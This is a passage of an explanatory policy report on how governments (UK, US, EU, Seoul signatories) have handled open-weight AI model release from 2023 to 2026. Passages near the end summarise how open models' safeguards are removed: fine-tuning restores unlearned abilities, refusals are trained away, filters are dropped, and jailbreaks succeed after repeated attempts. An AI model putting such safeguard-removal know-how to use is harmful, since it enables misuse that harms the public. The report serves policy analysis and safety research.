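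The companies were divided as well. *Open Season* (2023), a Politico newsletter item, put OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and Meta, Stability AI and the research group Eleuther on the other. But companies didn't sign the Declaration, so any influence they had on it went through governments. Meyer mentions a flurry of lobbying before the summit but doesn't say what anyone asked for. Mistral's connection to the French government is the clearest route such influence could have taken, but nobody has shown that the company influenced the wording.

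The division explains the testing agreement better than it explains the Declaration, because companies took part in the agreement. OpenAI and Meta could both agree to let outsiders test their models, but they could not have agreed on whether a developer should publish the weights afterwards.

### The American consultation

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 told the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics, campaigners and others about the risks, benefits and possible regulation of dual-use foundation models whose weights are "widely available". The order defined dual-use foundation models as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition included models that people could easily modify to become dangerous, even if the developer had added safeguards.

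The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. As NTIA explains, it considered three approaches:

- restrict the availability of weights
- keep evaluating open models, and build up the ability to respond quickly if a specific danger appears
- accept open release or actively promote it.

It chose the second approach, and NTIA (2024) announced the result on 30 July, nine months after the order. NTIA found too little evidence about the marginal risks of open models to justify restricting them at that time. It wanted the government to collect better evidence and keep the option of restricting "certain future classes" of weights.

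NTIA's answer had the same immediate effect as the Declaration's silence, since developers could go on publishing model weights. But NTIA gave a reason for its decision, identified the kind of evidence that could change it, and recommended that the US government keep looking for that evidence.

The approach can only work on models whose weights have not been published. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the frontier, a week before NTIA announced its conclusions, so any restriction that followed would have come too late for that model.

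President Trump rescinded the order after taking office in January 2025, and OpenUK describes American policy as swinging towards "a light-touch, anti-regulation approach". CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, has still done some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted, testing the main Chinese open models and comparing them with American closed ones. The evidence is therefore better than in 2024, although the rescinded order no longer requires the government to consider how to use it.

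### The European exemption

The EU was writing rules for open models while the summit took place. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a version of the AI Act that exempted most open-source AI components. The exemption didn't cover foundation models, so Meta would have had to meet the same requirements for Llama 2 as OpenAI for GPT-4.

France objected to strict rules for powerful models, and Pouget writes that its attempt to weaken them "almost sank" the Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, about five weeks after Bletchley. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partially exempts developers that publish a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and to businesses building on their models, but they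 still have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A licence with special conditions for very large companies, like Llama 2's, probably doesn't qualify.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models have to test them and reduce serious risks whether or not the weights are public.

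Developers can check whether a model exceeds a computing threshold before they release it, but the threshold can be a poor guide to the model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a third of the threshold amount for V3, while OpenAI used about twice that amount for GPT-4, the weaker model. The Act would therefore presume systemic risk in GPT-4 but not in V3, whose weights are public. The European Commission can add a model to the category on other grounds, but the weights may already be public by the time it notices the model.

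The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the model is open, this would stop the developer from distributing it but would not affect the copies people already have. So the EU decided which duties open developers should have, but its main remedy for a dangerous model still works much better on closed models.

### The effect of waiting

Publishing weights was legal in 2023, so developers could keep doing it while governments postponed the question. A decision on open release can apply only to future models, so the longer governments take to reach it, the more models fall outside it. On most subjects, a government that waits can still apply its decision to everything already on the market, for example by banning a dangerous toy and ordering shops to take it off the shelves.

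The governments at Bletchley made a defensible choice not to immediately restrict the open release of models like Llama 2 and Falcon. The open models of 2023 were far less capable than today's, and a ban would have delayed research and products that people could otherwise have had for years. NTIA spent nine months on the question and still didn't find enough evidence for restrictions.

The choice is harder to defend for later models, because the governments at Bletchley had agreed on nothing that would make them reconsider. For example, they could have postponed the decision until an open model passed a particular test of hacking ability, or asked a named body to report by a certain date. Instead they left it to the hosts of the next two summits. South Korea dropped "safety" from its summit's name and added innovation and inclusion as central themes. France, the next host, had made open-source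 AI a core part of its national strategy, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. When the Paris summit took place in February 2025, GZERO Media found the French government more focused on attracting investment than on leading Europe's approach to regulation.

Some governments are still working out how to describe openness. The Open Source Initiative's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) records that in June 2026 the G7 countries' digital ministers endorsed a document on the benefits of openness and clearer terms for it. China's position may be changing as its models improve. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes President Xi again promoting open source at a conference in Shanghai, while public reports indicated that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced models.

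## The 2024 policy response and the international scientific report

The UK government first set out a policy on open release in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. It wanted developers to assess the risks of powerful models before releasing them, but did not require this. The companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul that May promised to set their own thresholds. The scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley describes open-weight models in increasing detail but sets no threshold. As of late 2026, the UK appears to have no law or binding rule on whether a developer may publish the weights of a general-purpose model.

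### The February 2024 consultation response

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) is the UK government's response to the public consultation on the AI Regulation White Paper. It is a command paper, meaning a minister formally presented it to Parliament, and it states government policy, unlike the discussion paper and its annexes.

The government wrote that open release had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability", and that some openness would remain critical to science. It also wrote that open release can make misuse worse, and that it wanted the risks of every powerful and potentially dangerous system to be thoroughly assessed before release. This was firmer than the 2023 guidance, which only asked developers to consider the risks of open-sourcing. But it only stated the government's view, and developers were not required to follow it.

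The government saw growing agreement on testing the most powerful models before deployment, including those a developer might release openly. It thought the results could affect "the deployment options available for a model". Although the government didn't say so, this implies that a model with bad enough results might have to be offered only through an API.

Any future duties would apply only to the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The government suggested identifying them by combining the computing power used in training with scores on tests of risky abilities. Half of those who answered the relevant question thought computing power was a poor guide. The government replied that some controls might have to be in place before anyone knows what a model can do, and that developers know before training starts how much computing power they plan to use.

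That is a good reason to base rules about training on computing power, but a weaker one for rules about publishing weights, because by then the developer has a finished model it can test. The government proposed a way of setting thresholds but gave no figure for either measure.

It came closest to proposing a restriction in a list of questions for later work, including "Should certain capabilities trigger controls on open release?" The list also covered how to set the thresholds, what the controls could be and what harm they might do.

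The government would legislate only if several conditions held:

- Existing measures were no longer adequate, and it had found targeted ones that would work.
- It could not be confident that everyone relevant would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risk.
- New rules would significantly reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

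Open-weight models make the second condition easy to meet but the last one hard. Voluntary restraint fails if a single capable developer anywhere declines to take part, because people can download that developer's model instead. If that developer is abroad, in Hangzhou for example, a British law may not stop it either, and so might reduce the risk very little. The government acknowledged part of this problem. It warned that voluntary measures would be much harder to manage if more companies built highly capable models, and said it would keep assessing whether new rules needed to reach beyond the UK.

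The consultation gave ministers no clear direction. Some respondents worried about wider access to AI, including through open source and leaks, and a similar number stressed the importance of open source to innovation and trust. The government used "some" to mean between a tenth and a fifth of respondents.

The government promised to consult experts on open release in the summer of 2024 and, by the end of the year, to publish an update on new duties for developers and revise its guidance on safety processes. Rishi Sunak's government lost the general election that July, before most of this was due. The Labour government that replaced it said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models.

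### The House of Lords committee

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) four days before the consultation response. The committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. It warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and of a few companies taking control of the market.

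Computer Weekly reports that the committee recommended a close assessment of the benefits and risks of open models compared with closed ones. The committee didn't ask for a rule on open models, which it thought offered more access and competition but could be harder to control.

The committee and the government therefore wanted much the same next step for different reasons. Ministers were mainly worried about people misusing dangerous models, while the committee was at least as worried about who would own safe models as it was about misuse. In the consultation response, the government addressed some of the committee's concerns by promising to consider how any rules on open models would affect competition.

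Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Lords debate on the committee's findings on 21 November 2024. Tina Stowell, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, told the new government to "avoid policies that limit open source AI development". Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* reports that she was also concerned about rules that would shut out smaller companies. Her advice is hard to reconcile with the capability-based controls that ministers had raised in February, unless they could show that such controls would leave almost all open development unaffected.

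### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea hosted the second AI summit in May 2024 and announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model.

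The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate". One company could therefore decide that a model was too dangerous to publish while another published a model with the same abilities, and both could be keeping their promises.

The commitments have no separate rule for open release. They mention weights only in connection with security, where the companies promise to protect "unreleased" ones. Without that word, the promise would have prevented Meta from publishing any weights.

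One of the general promises is still harder for open developers to keep. It requires companies to consider how well their safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". People routinely train open models to stop refusing requests, so companies can easily foresee this misuse. A company that took the promise seriously would give almost no credit to an open model's refusals when assessing its risk.

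The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined much as it was for the Bletchley summit. On a strict reading, developers whose open models trail the frontier could therefore sign them without taking on obligations for most of what they publish.

The first 16 signatories included developers of open-weight models such as Meta, Mistral, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have built some of the strongest open models, were not among the 20.

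Not every company that signed the commitments published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names 12 signatories that had and six that hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Five of those six publish model weights. Openness may not be the reason, since Meta and Nvidia also publish weights and did publish frameworks, and some of the six are fairly small. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since helped Concordia AI write a framework for open models. Still, the commitments seem to have had the least effect on companies that can't withdraw their models after release.

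At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU also set out to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. China, which now produces most of the best open models, did not join them.

### The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley

Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed the DSIT discussion paper, became chair of the scientific report. The UK's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat, but independent experts controlled the content, and it is not UK policy. The treatment of open models has grown with almost every edition:

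| Edition | Where it discusses open models | How it treats marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | One paragraph on risk factors | As the right comparison for deliberate misuse |
| First full report, January 2025 | A section in the chapter on risks | As a widely agreed measure |
| Second update, November 2025 | Part of a chapter on safeguards | Not discussed |
| Second full report, February 2026 | A section in the chapter on managing risk | As one approach, with warnings |

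The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) drew on 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It clearly builds on the DSIT paper. One of its risk factors is that tracking how people use AI models is very difficult, and it gives the same three reasons as the DSIT paper for tracking use: liability, misuse and malfunctions. However, it moves open release to a different risk factor, the speed at which a faulty or dangerous model can spread around the world.

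The international scientific report, led by Bengio, makes a clearer argument than the DSIT paper because it separates faults from deliberate misuse. If an open model gives bad medical advice, thousands of outsiders can look for the cause, and the developer can publish a corrected version that most users will want. Someone may also have built a customised version without the fault. None of this helps if the model can assist with a cyberattack, because a criminal will keep using the version that does what he wants.

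For misuse, the interim report adopts the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues had developed, which compares an open model with closed models and internet search. But it doesn't apply the test to any particular danger, and it states that it does not assess the overall impact of open models. The UK government, which was supporting the report, had asked three months earlier whether some capabilities should trigger controls. The report offers a way to approach that question but no evidence about which capabilities should trigger them.

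The first full report, published in January 2025, had a separate section on open-weight models. It described a broad consensus that these models should be judged by their marginal risk, but noted that most research did not measure that risk.

### The 2025 updates

Bengio's team published two shorter updates later in 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for an annual report. The first covered new capabilities and their risks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards.

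The interim report had discussed what people could do with an open model. The second update could cite evidence of actual harm, because people had modified image models to make child sexual abuse material and fine-tuned numerous other models for harmful tasks. This is strong evidence about one kind of misuse, but it doesn't show that open language models have helped anyone build a weapon.

Researchers had hoped to protect open models through "unlearning", or training a finished model to lose a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could restore the ability. Filtering the training data worked better, but they judged safeguards for open models "immature" overall.

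They recommended treating safety as a series of layers, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Open models benefit less from this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters the answers and monitors its customers, and each layer independently stops 80% of misuse. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, gets past all three. Anyone who downloads the same model can run it without the filter or the monitoring, which leaves only the refusals, so 20% of misuse gets through, or all of it if they also train the refusals away.

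Real layers aren't independent, and the update describes attacks designed to get through several at once. Closed models are also less secure than the example suggests. Given ten attempts, skilled attackers could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, that chance is about 6.7% (1 − 0.5^(1/10)). A company that runs its own model can limit the number of attempts, and banning a user after three would reduce the user's chance of success to about 19%. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep trying indefinitely.

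The update also discusses ways to trace open models, which could reduce the problem that worried DSIT in 2023. A developer can hide a distinctive pattern in the weights before publishing them. Researchers are also developing ways to tell whether one model was fine-tuned from another, even if neither has a hidden pattern. If investigators recovered the model used in a cyberattack, this could help them identify the original model, but not who had modified it. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad tracking could expose legitimate research to surveillance.

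### The 2026 report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, covers open models in its chapter on managing risk. The report treats open-weight models as having become an established part of the industry that governments have to deal with.

The international scientific report uses more precise terms for model release than the UK's 2023 papers did, with seven categories instead of three. They range from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public without restrictions. Four of the seven count as closed, including services that let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it.

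The report is also more specific about the benefits. Hospitals can run an open model on their own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Developers can adapt one to a language with too few speakers to interest a large American firm. According to the report, these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. That is similar to what the UK had written about "low-risk" models in 2023, and the report also doesn't specify how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

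In 2024 the interim international scientific report suggested that customised versions of an open model might escape the original's flaws. The 2026 report warns that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Both can be true, but for a business that has changed only a small part of the model, it is safer to assume the flaws remain.

Marginal risk also carried less weight than before. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI calls it "one approach" to judging open models, and explains that it is difficult to estimate and can add up over successive releases.

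In the section's strongest sentence, the report says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without ...", using both the tests for closed models and extra ones that allow for fine-tuning. This is surprising in a report that makes no specific policy recommendations, and it goes slightly further than the UK's position of February 2024 because it calls for more testing of open models than of closed ones. But it requires only an evaluation, so a developer could run every test, find a dangerous ability and still publish the weights without contradicting it.

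The report also covers society's own defences against harm that safeguards don't prevent. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. This works equally well whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Such defences suit open models because they don't depend on controlling the model. According to the report, there is little evidence yet on how well most of them work against misuse of AI.

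The 2026 report has less political backing than the interim version in one important respect. The 2024 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the countries listed in 2026 still include China and no longer include the US. The company reviewers included Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face but no Chinese developer of open models, so the companies whose releases the section most concerns had no formal part in reviewing it.

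### UK law in late 2026

None of these documents created a legal duty for developers who want to publish weights. The consultation response left legislation for later, the Seoul commitments are voluntary, and the scientific report is a review of evidence. A company in Manchester could therefore train a highly capable language model and put it online without asking the British government for permission or showing it any test results. If the company also offered the model in the EU, the AI Act's rules would apply there.

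General laws still cover much of what people do with open models. Fraud is a crime whichever model the fraudster uses, and data protection and copyright law can affect how developers train models. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, also targeted some models themselves, with an offence of possessing or supplying an AI model designed to make images of child sexual abuse. That offence doesn't restrict the release of general-purpose weights.

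General laws also tend to hold whoever is last in the supply chain responsible. In its 2024 response, the UK government described a fictional accountancy firm that buys recruitment software from a British company. The software runs on a foreign company's model, which discriminates because it was trained on biased employment records. If a rejected applicant sues, the accountancy firm will usually be liable under equality law, although the foreign developer was in the best position to prevent the problem. The government thought legal responsibility was less clear for highly capable general-purpose models than for any other AI systems. Open release makes this worse, because the firm might have downloaded the model from a stranger who had modified it, and have no contract with anyone.

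The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test both open and closed systems. The institute knows more about dangerous models than any other UK body, but the government stated that it "is not a regulator". If it finds a dangerous ability before release, it can ask the developer to add safeguards or keep the weights private, but the developer can refuse.
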